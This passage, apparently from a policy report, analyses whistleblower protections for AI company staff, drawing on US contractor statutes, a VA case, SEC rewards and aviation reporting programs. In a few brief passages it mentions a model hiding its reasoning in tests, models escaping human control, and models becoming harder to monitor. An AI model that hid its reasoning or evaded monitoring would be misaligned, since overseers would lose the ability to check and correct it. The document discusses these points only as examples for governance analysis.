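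If the company retaliates, a whistleblower has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates and reports to the head of the agency. If the agency denies relief, or does not decide within 210 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The contributing-factor test applies. She can recover her job, back pay, other compensation and legal fees, but not the double back pay that the Grassley bill would provide. Under the statute, no agreement can waive her rights, but a federal appeals court held in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) that this does not prevent companies from sending such claims to private arbitration.

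### Which AI warnings these laws reach

An engineer in San Francisco who finds that a model helps human hackers attack hospitals cannot report this as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. If her employer is a federal contractor, however, the contractor statutes may protect her when she takes the same finding to an inspector general or a member of Congress. She would not need to find a violation of law or estimate the number of deaths. Other warnings fit less well:

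| Warning | Do the contractor laws protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier faked safety tests to win a federal contract | Yes | This is a violation of law related to the competition for a contract |
| A model that an agency uses gives practical help with making a pathogen | Probably | The danger is specific and threatens public health |
| A model that no agency buys gives the same help | Arguably | The text does not clearly require the danger to involve a contract |
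| Weak security could let a foreign state steal a model's weights | Only in some cases | The statutes do not mention national security, but the contract may be subject to federal security rules |
| The next generation of models might escape human control | Probably not | The danger is too general |
| An agency plans to use a model for lawful surveillance that the employee opposes | Probably not | She is objecting to a policy |

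The employee must also work for a contractor, and it can be unclear whether she does. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with a subsidiary called OpenAI Public Sector LLC. If a researcher worked for a different OpenAI entity, the company could argue that she was not the contractor's employee. The company might also argue that the defense statute did not cover the agreement, because it was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement that agencies use for prototypes in place of an ordinary procurement contract.

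In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer agencies their chatbots for $1. Such a low price would make it hard for a whistleblower to show a gross waste of federal funds, but it would not affect a report of danger to public health.

The general statute excludes the intelligence agencies. It does not protect a contractor's employee who reports something about those agencies' activities, or something learned while working for them. A separate law protects some reports by intelligence contractors' staff, mainly those made to officials and the congressional intelligence committees. The exclusion could matter more as the agencies use more AI, because the uses that worry an engineer most may be secret.

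Trade secrets remain a problem, as they do under the Grassley bill, because federal trade-secret immunity would not clearly protect an engineer who gave an inspector general confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law.

### Confidentiality agreements that block reports

A separate procurement rule bars federal contractors from making employees or subcontractors sign confidentiality agreements that restrict them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to a federal investigator. Congress first imposed it in a 2015 spending law. A contractor with such an agreement must tell its employees that the restriction no longer applies, and must put the same rule in its subcontracts.

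In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that an OpenAI confidentiality agreement required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The rule would probably have applied to that agreement if OpenAI held a covered contract at the time. The rule protects employees before they report anything, whereas a ban on retaliation helps them only afterward.

The rule covers only reports of waste, fraud and abuse in the performance of a government contract. An agreement that stopped an engineer from reporting a dangerous commercial model would not clearly break it. A pure non-disparagement clause would not clearly break it either, because the rule is about agreements not to disclose company information. The rule also does not apply to confidentiality agreements that a contractor's staff sign at a federal agency's request, so an agency could use one to hide a failing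 AI project.

### What a purchasing clause would have to specify

An agency could fill several of these gaps by putting its own terms in a contract, but recent federal AI purchasing policy has concentrated on other things. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put "unbiased AI" principles into their contracts for large language models, and to ask suppliers for a way for users to report outputs that violate them. This helps a government clerk who sees a bad answer, but not the supplier's engineer who knows why the model gave it. There seems to be no published federal AI clause from 2025 or 2026 that protects such an engineer.

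To protect her, a clause would have to settle these points:

- **People.** It should name the supplier's affiliates, individual contractors and outside evaluators, so that the supplier cannot avoid the clause by signing through a subsidiary.
- **Models.** It should state whether it covers only the product the agency buys, or also the supplier's commercial and internal models.
- **Warnings.** It could use the "substantial and specific danger" standard and add national security.
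- **Recipients.** It could add the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the technical staff to understand a warning, and the accord's internal teams and external auditors.
- **Secrets.** The supplier would agree not to sue over confidential information that an employee reasonably needed to disclose, and the agency would agree to protect it.
- **Remedies.** It should say what the agency can do if the supplier retaliates, such as withholding payment or ending the contract, and what the employee herself can recover.

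Remedies are the hardest to get right because the employee is not a party to the contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court did not let health clinics sue drug makers for violating pricing agreements they had signed with the government, even though the agreements were meant to benefit such clinics. An employee who sued could face the same objection. The agency could avoid it by requiring the supplier to put the promise into each employee's contract, which the employee could then enforce.

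A supplier might reasonably ask that employees never send model weights, that they use a secure channel, and that officials connected to a competitor not see the reports. These conditions would place little burden on staff. A demand that employees always report to the company first would burden them more, because the company might learn who they were before any official did. The supplier would also resist covering models that the agency does not buy, and an agency that needs the product urgently might give way.

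### The Veterans Affairs employee

A government's own staff can be in a better legal position than a supplier's. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a technologist who joined the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in October 2020, under a federal fellowship program, to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The VA had an AI tool that was supposed to cut three to five days from each decision and save $1.5 million in labor.

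He tested the tool, found that it made wrong predictions, and told his supervisor in March 2021. A larger analysis of 716,000 claims showed that it was slowing decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims. In April he described the problems in a blog post, which the VA approved. The department then repackaged the tool without changing the underlying classifier and put it back into use, so in May he went to the chief technology officer.

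The VA withdrew the tool in July because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the technologist's contract. The VA removed him on July 7, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' retaliation cases, dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction, but the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed on September 22, 2026. The court found that he had plausibly alleged gross mismanagement because the VA handles more than 1.5 million claims a year and had resumed using an unmodified tool on live claims. He did not have to allege that the tool was illegal or endangered anyone's health. The court decided only that the board must hear his case. He still has to prove that his warnings contributed to the loss of his job more than five years ago.

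The Whistleblower Protection Act does not limit who may receive most disclosures, so a federal employee's blog post could be protected. An employee of a company that supplies an AI tool to the government can report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, but is protected only when reporting to certain recipients. A blog post is not protected, and telling a supervisor might not be. Unlike a federal employee, a contractor's employee can eventually take the case to a jury.

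The case also illustrates a risk of relying on the buyer to protect a supplier's staff. An agency that has promoted an AI tool may be as reluctant as the supplier to hear that the tool fails. The contractor statutes address this risk by forbidding a company to retaliate even at an official's request, unless the official has issued a mandatory order within their authority. They also let the employee report to Congress or an inspector general instead of relying on the office that bought the tool.

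## Evidence from aviation, finance and other industries

The laws that protect AI staff are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Other industries have more experience. Finance regulators pay whistleblowers, and US airlines negotiate with unions over how leniently to treat employees who report mistakes. The best studies suggest that people report more when they can earn a reward, or when losing their job would cost them less. But most of this evidence is about fraud and broken safety rules, and many warnings from AI staff involve neither.

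### Thirty known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to help governments design an office that would receive and investigate tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower and their motives, the organization and the wrongdoing.

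The figures are ranges where the evidence left a question open. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three more may have, which gives a range of 57 to 67 percent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization they reported | 90–93% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
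| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Saw their career suffer | 43–57% |
| Saw their career benefit | 17–30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organization, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. This is somewhat encouraging for companies that want staff to raise problems internally, since many people try that first and go outside later, often after several attempts.

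The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who succeeded in exposing something and became well known for it, so it leaves out people whom nobody believed and people who kept quiet. Some whistleblowers probably became famous because their employers punished them, which would make the retaliation figure too high. Other employers may have frightened people into giving up, which would make it too low. Even if these 30 people were typical of all whistleblowers, the sample is so small that the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. Beri built and analyzed the dataset, so the judgments about motive are largely those of one researcher.

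The low figure for anonymity is probably the least reliable, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely end up on lists of famous ones. Beri and Baker make this point too, and add that many of the whistleblowers were under great stress and may not have been thinking clearly about how to protect themselves. All four who sought anonymity got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

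The study also cannot show that any protection works, because it doesn't compare people who had protection with people who lacked it. It is more useful as a list of the obstacles to reporting that a law has to address. At least 43 percent of the whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of retaliation, at least 47 percent faced social harm such as losing status among their peers, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. A ban on retaliation helps only with the fear of retaliation. SB 53's monthly updates to people who report internally could reduce the doubt. No statute can do much about the social harm, which may be high in AI because the industry is small and many of its researchers know each other.

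### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They suggest paying whistleblowers a large share of any fine, and setting fines high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the rules. They also suggest banning retaliation and offering witness protection to people who face violence. The office would accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform, and invest in cybersecurity to keep the sender's name secret. It would need enough staff to process tips well. It would also need publicity and training so people know it exists, and visible support from officials and industry leaders so people trust it. It could also advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

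The advice service may be the most useful of these for AI staff. An engineer in California has to work out whether SB 53 covers her and whether the danger she has found counts as catastrophic, and she could make a serious mistake on either question. An adviser who answered her questions before she reported anything would help her more than a remedy she might win years later.

Publicity also seems worthwhile. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblower programs, or doubt that the regulator will investigate. AIWI has similar evidence about AI staff and their own companies' policies.

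Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, but its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes more than 14,000 of them to two people, so the workload is less extreme than it sounds. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, since far fewer people work at frontier developers, but it would need staff who could tell whether a test result was alarming. Such people are expensive, and AI companies also want to hire them.

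### How the SEC pays whistleblowers

The best-known whistleblower reward program is the SEC's, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's old exit agreements made staff give up these rewards.

To earn an award, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. If 30 percent is $5 million or less and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, the SEC presumes she should get the full 30 percent, though it can pay less if she gave only limited help.

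In larger cases, the SEC can raise the award percentage for important information and continued help, or lower it for unreasonable delay or involvement in the misconduct. In fiscal year 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Whistleblowers don't have to report internally first, but doing so can increase the award. An AI program could copy this rule to address companies' complaint that whistleblowers bypass their internal channels. Staff would have a reason to use those channels and would keep their right to go straight to the government.

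The SEC's whistleblower awards vary a lot from year to year. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* puts them at $600 million for fiscal year 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025. In fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the SEC paid more than $158 million in 65 awards, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The regulator of commodity and derivatives markets, which runs a similar program, awarded more than $193 million that year, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen (2026). The National Law Review put the SEC's awards from 2011 to 2024 at over $2.2 billion, and the 2025 and 2026 awards bring the total to more than $2.4 billion.

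Most people who apply for an SEC whistleblower award get nothing. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and issued final denials to 275, often because its staff had not used the person's information. One whistleblower identified key witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time, but received no money because the SEC had not collected any. An AI engineer earning several hundred thousand dollars a year would be unwise to give up her job for the chance of an award.

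### Whether rewards and job security change behavior

*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) tests whether companies commit less fraud when their staff can earn a reward for reporting it. This is hard to test because the Dodd-Frank program began to cover all US public companies at nearly the same time, in 2011, leaving no obvious comparison group.

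Before the federal whistleblower program began in 2011, some states already had false claims acts, which pay people who report fraud against the state. If a state's pension fund had invested in a company, accounting fraud at that company could count as fraud against the state, and an employee who reported it could earn a reward. The federal program therefore changed less for companies in those pension portfolios. Berger and Lee compared them with companies whose employees could first earn such rewards in 2011. They measured fraud risk with the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is to have manipulated them.

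Compared with the other companies, the estimated probability of fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12 to 22 percent of its existing level. Berger and Lee multiply the midpoint, 17 percent, by another study's estimate that 11.2 percent of large public companies are committing fraud. On those numbers, the program prevents fraud at 1.9 percent of large public companies.

Dodd-Frank introduced rewards and stronger protection from retaliation together, so this result alone cannot show which of them mattered. Berger and Lee also found that the probability of fraud fell by 11.5 percent when companies first became exposed to the state acts. The effect was larger where the state offered whistleblowers more money, which suggests that the rewards contributed to the fall.

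This is good evidence, but the F-score is an estimate, and a company can have a high score without committing fraud. The study also doesn't count the program's costs. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that the program had no significant effect on audit fees. It also cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the SEC program often ignored its own rules and had been a boon for law firms that hired former SEC officials.

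A study of workplace safety is closer to the situation of AI staff, because it involves danger and no reward for whistleblowers. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) examined what happened after large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job. Employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The effects were concentrated at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

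Unemployment benefits would make little difference to most AI engineers, since California's were still capped at $450 a week in 2025, a small fraction of their pay. AI staff mostly fear losing their equity and, if they are foreign, their visas. By the same logic, a law that protected both should lead to more reports, even if it paid no rewards. This is a guess about a very different group of workers, but it seems reasonable.

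A review of laboratory and field experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, also found that money makes people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had conflicting results on whether money weakens the moral motives that most whistleblowers seem to have. Only 27 percent of people in the 30 cases had a financial motive, but this is weak evidence about rewards because only four of the cases used a procedure that could have led to a payment.

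Deterrence is harder at AI companies than at the companies in these studies when only a few employees know about a violation and they hold a lot of company stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because so much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A few dozen people who have seen a secret test result and hold most of their wealth in the company's stock have a strong reason to stay loyal, because a scandal would reduce the value of their shares.

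### Rewards when nobody has broken a rule

A program like the SEC's, which pays whistleblowers up to 30 percent of a fine, cannot pay anyone when there is no fine. If a company breaks no law by releasing a model that can help someone make a bioweapon, no agency can fine it. An engineer who reported the danger would then get no reward, even though she may have done more good than any of the SEC's whistleblowers.

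Even where an AI company has broken a rule, the fine may be too small to fund a substantial reward. A large developer that violates SB 53's transparency rules faces at most $1 million per violation. The SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so under its terms a whistleblower who reported a single violation would get nothing. Without that threshold, a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, well under a year's pay for many AI engineers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a violation lasted 90 days and the government collected the maximum, the same percentages would yield $9 million to $27 million. Rewards could therefore work for AI, but only after legislators create duties with large penalties.

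Beri and Baker design their office to uncover companies that break AI regulations, so it would not address dangers that break no law. They also warn that a very generous program could make companies resist other rules, such as audits, and suggest introducing rewards gradually.

Rewards also raise the question of who should be eligible. Some people, such as auditors, already have good reasons to find and report wrongdoing, so full rewards might be excessive for them. An AI company's safety testers are much like auditors. If a law reduced or denied their rewards for that reason, the people most likely to find a dangerous ability would have the least to gain from reporting it.

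A government could instead pay a fixed sum for a warning about a danger, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Someone would then have to judge whether the danger was real. That would be hardest for the most useful warnings, because if the company acts in time, no disaster happens to prove the whistleblower right. Compensating whistleblowers for their losses avoids this problem, since lost pay and equity are easier to measure. The double back pay in the Grassley bill is closer to this approach than to the SEC's.

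### Negotiated leniency in aviation

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a voluntary program that began in the 1990s, airline employees can report safety problems, including their own errors, without the usual punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline and usually a union sign a memorandum of understanding that covers one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics.

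Suppose a pilot descends below the altitude that a controller assigned. The process works roughly like this:

1. The pilot files a report, usually within a day or so.
2. An event review committee considers it. The committee has one member each from the FAA, the airline and the union.
3. The members try to agree on whether to accept the report, what went wrong and how to fix it. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides.
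4. If they accept the report, the FAA does not seek a fine or suspend the pilot's license, and the airline does not use the report to discipline the pilot.
5. The pilot completes any training that the committee requires. A pilot who refuses can lose the protection.

The committee rejects reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety. A pilot who files late can still qualify if the FAA had no other way of learning about the event. As this exception shows, the FAA gives up penalties it could seldom have imposed, because it would not have known about the mistake, and in return learns about hazards before they cause an accident.

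Whistleblower statutes are designed for people who report someone else's wrongdoing. Aviation has such a statute, and the Grassley bill borrows its procedure. Aviation also has the Aviation Safety Action Program, which protects people who report their own mistakes. This is valuable because the person who made a mistake often knows the most about it. However, in 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA's unclear guidance left the program open to misuse as an amnesty.

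### When airlines and unions let the agreements lapse

The agreements have to be renewed periodically, and any party can leave. Several airlines and their pilots' unions failed to renew theirs in the late 2000s. Delta's program lapsed in 2006. American Airlines' program, the earliest, began in 1994 and ended in October 2008 after the company and the Allied Pilots Association could not agree on when the company could discipline pilots who had made reports.

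Pilots at these airlines still had some protection because they could report to a separate system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports to NASA within ten days. But that waiver does not bind the airline, so pilots again had to worry that their employer would punish them. The airlines lost information too, because NASA's reports do not identify a pilot they could question or retrain.

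Federal safety officials urged the airlines and unions to settle their differences, and the programs later resumed. There seems to be no good estimate of how many reports the airlines lost in the meantime, or whether the lapses made flying more dangerous. It is also hard to say how much the programs contribute to aviation safety overall. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft, notes that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. Aircraft design, pilot training and air traffic control presumably explain much of that record, which ended in January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people.

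The lapses show how fragile a negotiated protection is. The FAA wanted the programs to continue but could not make the airlines and unions agree. An AI company could abandon a promise to its staff at least as easily, so staff would still need a statute to fall back on.

### What AI developers could borrow from aviation

A joint committee could be useful in disputes like the ones at OpenAI. Under aviation's rules, a committee would have asked whether Jasmine Wang had opened the executive's email deliberately and reported it promptly, and whether Tomek Korbak had knowingly broken OpenAI's policies on outside evaluators. OpenAI would have been one of three parties to the decision instead of deciding alone. The committee might still have ruled against Wang and Korbak, but their colleagues would have had more reason to trust the result.

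The approach would also suit an engineer who knows that her team often disables a safety control to save time. If she could report this without getting herself or her colleagues fired, the company would probably learn about it sooner. The committee would be much less useful if executives had knowingly decided to release a dangerous model, because the choice would be deliberate and the company's own representative would be judging it. Staff reporting such a decision need whistleblower law and a recipient outside the company.

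Unions are one of three things that make the aviation program work but are scarce or missing in AI. Few AI developers have unionized staff, so at most of them nobody can sign an agreement on the staff's behalf or refuse to renew a bad one. The petition on pacing at OpenAI showed that staff can organize, but a petition does not create a body that can bargain. Staff could elect representatives instead, but these would have to be independent of the company, because federal labor law forbids employers to dominate groups that represent staff on working conditions. In 1993 the National Labor Relations Board found that the chemical company DuPont had broken this rule with several of its safety committees.

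AI also lacks a regulator that can offer staff leniency in exchange for reports. The FAA can offer it to pilots because it can suspend their licenses. AI engineers need no license, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but cannot punish the people who build them. AI staff need leniency from their employer instead. A regulator could encourage this by lowering the company's fines for problems that staff report early, but only where the company has a legal duty and faces a fine for breaking it.

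Finally, a review committee needs settled safety rules. When a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, the violation is clear, so the committee can spend its time on why it happened. According to *Certified Safe*, two of the main obstacles to licensing AI models are writing specific, comprehensive safety requirements and creating reliable experiments to check that a model meets them. Without such requirements, a committee at an AI company could spend most of its time arguing about whether anyone had made a mistake. It could begin with narrower questions that already have clear answers, such as whether someone skipped a test the company had promised to run, gave a model internet access against the rules, or left a copy of its weights on an unprotected server.

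## The dispute between staff protection and developers' control of research

Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes all protection for AI company employees who give warnings. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who attacked the 2024 "right to warn" letter, wrote that whistleblower protections "have to exist in some form". The two sides disagree about how far protection can go before a developer loses control of its research, meaning its freedom to decide what to build, test, release and keep secret.

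### Leaks of secrets and model weights

The letter's fourth request was to protect staff who publicly disclose confidential information as a last resort. Achiam called this "carte blanche" for safety staff to disclose whatever they saw fit, and warned that leaks from a frontier developer can be "outright dangerous" even when the leaker means well. *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Achiam's posts and several replies.

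Leaks are a real danger, especially leaks of model weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that stolen weights threaten national security, and that stolen training know-how could do similar harm. Sharing secrets with a trusted outsider also carries some risk. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

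But staff can usually warn officials without disclosing a model's weights. For example, an official can learn from a summary of the tests that a model helps with cyberattacks. Saunders, who signed the letter, accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. As one example of abuse, he describes an employee who puts unrelated intellectual property into a whistleblower form, hoping that it will leak.

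Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk, assuming the government keeps it secure, which is a large assumption. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the risk summaries that SB 53 makes developers send to the state. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

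Fear of leaks is a strong argument against protecting public disclosure, but a fairly weak one against protecting confidential reports to an official who can store them safely. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He supports the letter's first three requests but thinks the fourth goes too far, and he would like a regulator that could receive such information in confidence.

### Early results and research disagreements

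The trade groups' complaint that researchers can disagree about what is risky also raises a practical problem. An official who sees one alarming test result may not know that the model was unfinished, or that a second test failed to repeat the result. The company could then spend weeks answering questions about a fault it had already fixed. The groups similarly complained that a company may not know all the facts by SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

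The International AI Safety Report, quoted in the committee's analysis, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. An official who receives a whistleblower's report doesn't have to act on it at once, and can ask the company for its side. This works only if someone in the office can judge a test result.

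A harder case is an employee who loses an argument about research and then presents it as a safety report. Research disagreements and safety reports can overlap even when everyone is sincere. In their October 2026 letter, Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers whom OpenAI had fired, urged frontier companies not to go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. Their request is both a safety warning and an opinion about which models OpenAI should build.

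The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect mere disagreement with a lawful policy decision. SB 53 has no such explicit exclusion, but it requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific danger. An employee who reports only that a new model design is a mistake is giving an opinion. If she reports that the new model hid its reasoning in 40 of 200 tests, an official can check that, even if she also wanted a different design.

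### Candor inside the company

Achiam's best argument is that the law could harm safety. He described a "trust equilibrium" in which AI company leaders let staff worry publicly about catastrophe, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety staff claimed a right to share it, he predicted, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Safety staff would then know less, and the law might produce fewer useful warnings.

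Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into discussions about launches to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay a launch but trusting her to be reasonable. This doesn't quite answer Achiam, because Askell was describing objections raised within those discussions, and Achiam was worried about a colleague disclosing what she hears outside the company. Both relied mainly on their own experience.

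Fear of dismissal can also make employees less frank. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct can suddenly become a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

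A law that lists who may receive staff disclosures could reduce both problems. Under SB 53, a product manager and a safety colleague both know that the colleague is protected if she goes to the attorney general but not if she goes to a newspaper.

### The cost of an unclear standard

The trade groups wanted a "brightline threshold" for protected reports, and said existing law provides one by protecting reports of illegal conduct. They argued that this law already covers AI safety, citing section 6310 of California's Labor Code and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. By their own description, section 6310 covers unsafe working conditions and practices. They said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", which is wrong, because the Act is about fraud and securities violations. Neither law would protect a researcher who reports that a model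 can help someone make a pathogen.

They have a better point about SB 53's own standard, "specific and substantial danger", which leaves a lot open to legal dispute. A rule that protected only reports of illegal conduct would be clearer, but it works badly when the law lags behind the technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of the file-sharing service Napster, founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether it was legal, other services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005.

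Bullock and Arnold also consider whistleblower protections "minimally burdensome", because a company only has to refrain from retaliating. They note that bills such as SB 53 drew favorable reactions from two people they describe as libertarian-minded, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball.

This is mostly right, but it understates the burden. A company that wants to dismiss a weak performer who has also filed a report will want good records and legal advice first. SB 53 bans retaliation and also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates. Bommasani and colleagues add that covering contractors may require further channels and legal arrangements. All of this is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

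An unclear standard may harm staff more than companies, because a company can pay lawyers to interpret it, while an employee who guesses wrong can lose her job.

### What insiders know, and who judges it

The main argument for protecting staff is that they know things regulators don't. Bullock and Arnold write that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who can identify its risks. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose. On average, developers scored 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

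Katyal made a similar argument about biased algorithms in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. People who lose a job or a loan may not know that an algorithm discriminated against them, and the company can keep the code secret. Katyal notes that the law already relies on insiders to overcome such secrecy in finance and environmental protection.

A developer could reply that governments can get the same information through audits and mandatory reports, without encouraging staff to go around their managers. These tools help, but the company writes the reports and decides much of what an auditor sees. Securities regulators have both tools and still rely heavily on tips.

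Staff also argue that a company cannot fairly judge warnings about itself. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, as "well-drafted and thorough". But he said the company was under great commercial pressure, and that the teams applying the framework might have little recourse if they weren't given enough time to do the work properly. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it similarly warned that without the law's transparency rules, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and tell the public less.

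Companies can answer that a disaster would ruin them too, so they already have good reason to listen to staff who raise concerns. This argument is persuasive for hazards that mainly hurt the company, such as the theft of its model weights, but less so when the victims would be people outside the company and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

A whistleblower can lose her job, equity and visa, while everyone benefits from her warning, so fewer people will speak up than would be best for society. Mowshowitz argues that someone who has to break confidentiality in an emergency should do so and "take the consequences". This would discourage careless leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted a similar risk in 2024, though he did not reveal confidential information.

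As a general rule, however, it selects for people who can afford the consequences, and a worker's savings don't affect whether her warning is right. Mowshowitz himself thinks companies should at least not sue or blacklist staff who sound the alarm.

### Self-censorship in outside reviews

Silence inside a company can also mislead outsiders. Homewood and colleagues examine reviews in which an independent party checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. They count self-censorship by employees among the significant limits of such reviews, and give three kinds of reason for it:

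- **Psychological.** Employees fear retaliation from managers or peers, or doubt that speaking up will change anything.
- **Organizational.** They want to protect their pay, or work in a culture where people agree to keep quiet. One study found that groups may behave dishonestly when they share a reward. At an AI company, a rising valuation could be such a reward.
- **Legal.** They worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. A review can also create evidence of negligence if it shows that the company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly.

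Most of this evidence comes from other industries, so it does not show how often AI staff mislead reviewers. Homewood and colleagues also cite contrary research, which suggests that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management.

Beth Barnes founded the evaluator METR after leaving OpenAI. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that many researchers and company employees, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the wish to be a neutral expert, and the companies' informal power. For example, a company might become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. She did not recall the risk of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions.

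This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that evaluators, like the staff they interview, may censor themselves. A ban on retaliation would do little to stop a company from quietly ignoring an evaluator's calls.

A reviewer who hears nothing bad may wrongly conclude that a company is following its framework, which may lead the public to trust the company too much. This risk will become more pressing as companies hire the auditors they promised the White House by the end of 2026. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, strong whistleblower protections, and a clear explanation of what employees may tell reviewers. The explanation would cost almost nothing, and the researchers OpenAI fired have asked the company for something similar. In the most minimal review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer relies on sources such as public documents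 and organization charts and never speaks to employees, who therefore can't mislead the reviewer or correct the documents.

### The trade-secret immunity

Congress has already settled part of the dispute over secrets. In 2016 it gave whistleblowers immunity so that employers "cannot bully" them with lawsuits for trade-secret theft, according to a paper by the law firm Troutman. The text, in govinfo's *Economic espionage*, protects a person from civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade-secret law in two situations:

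1. She discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer. She must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".
2. She includes the secret in a document that she files under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

An employee who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation can also give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files it under seal and discloses it only as the court orders. The immunity also applies to contractors and consultants. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer can still sue an employee who did not get this notice, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from her.

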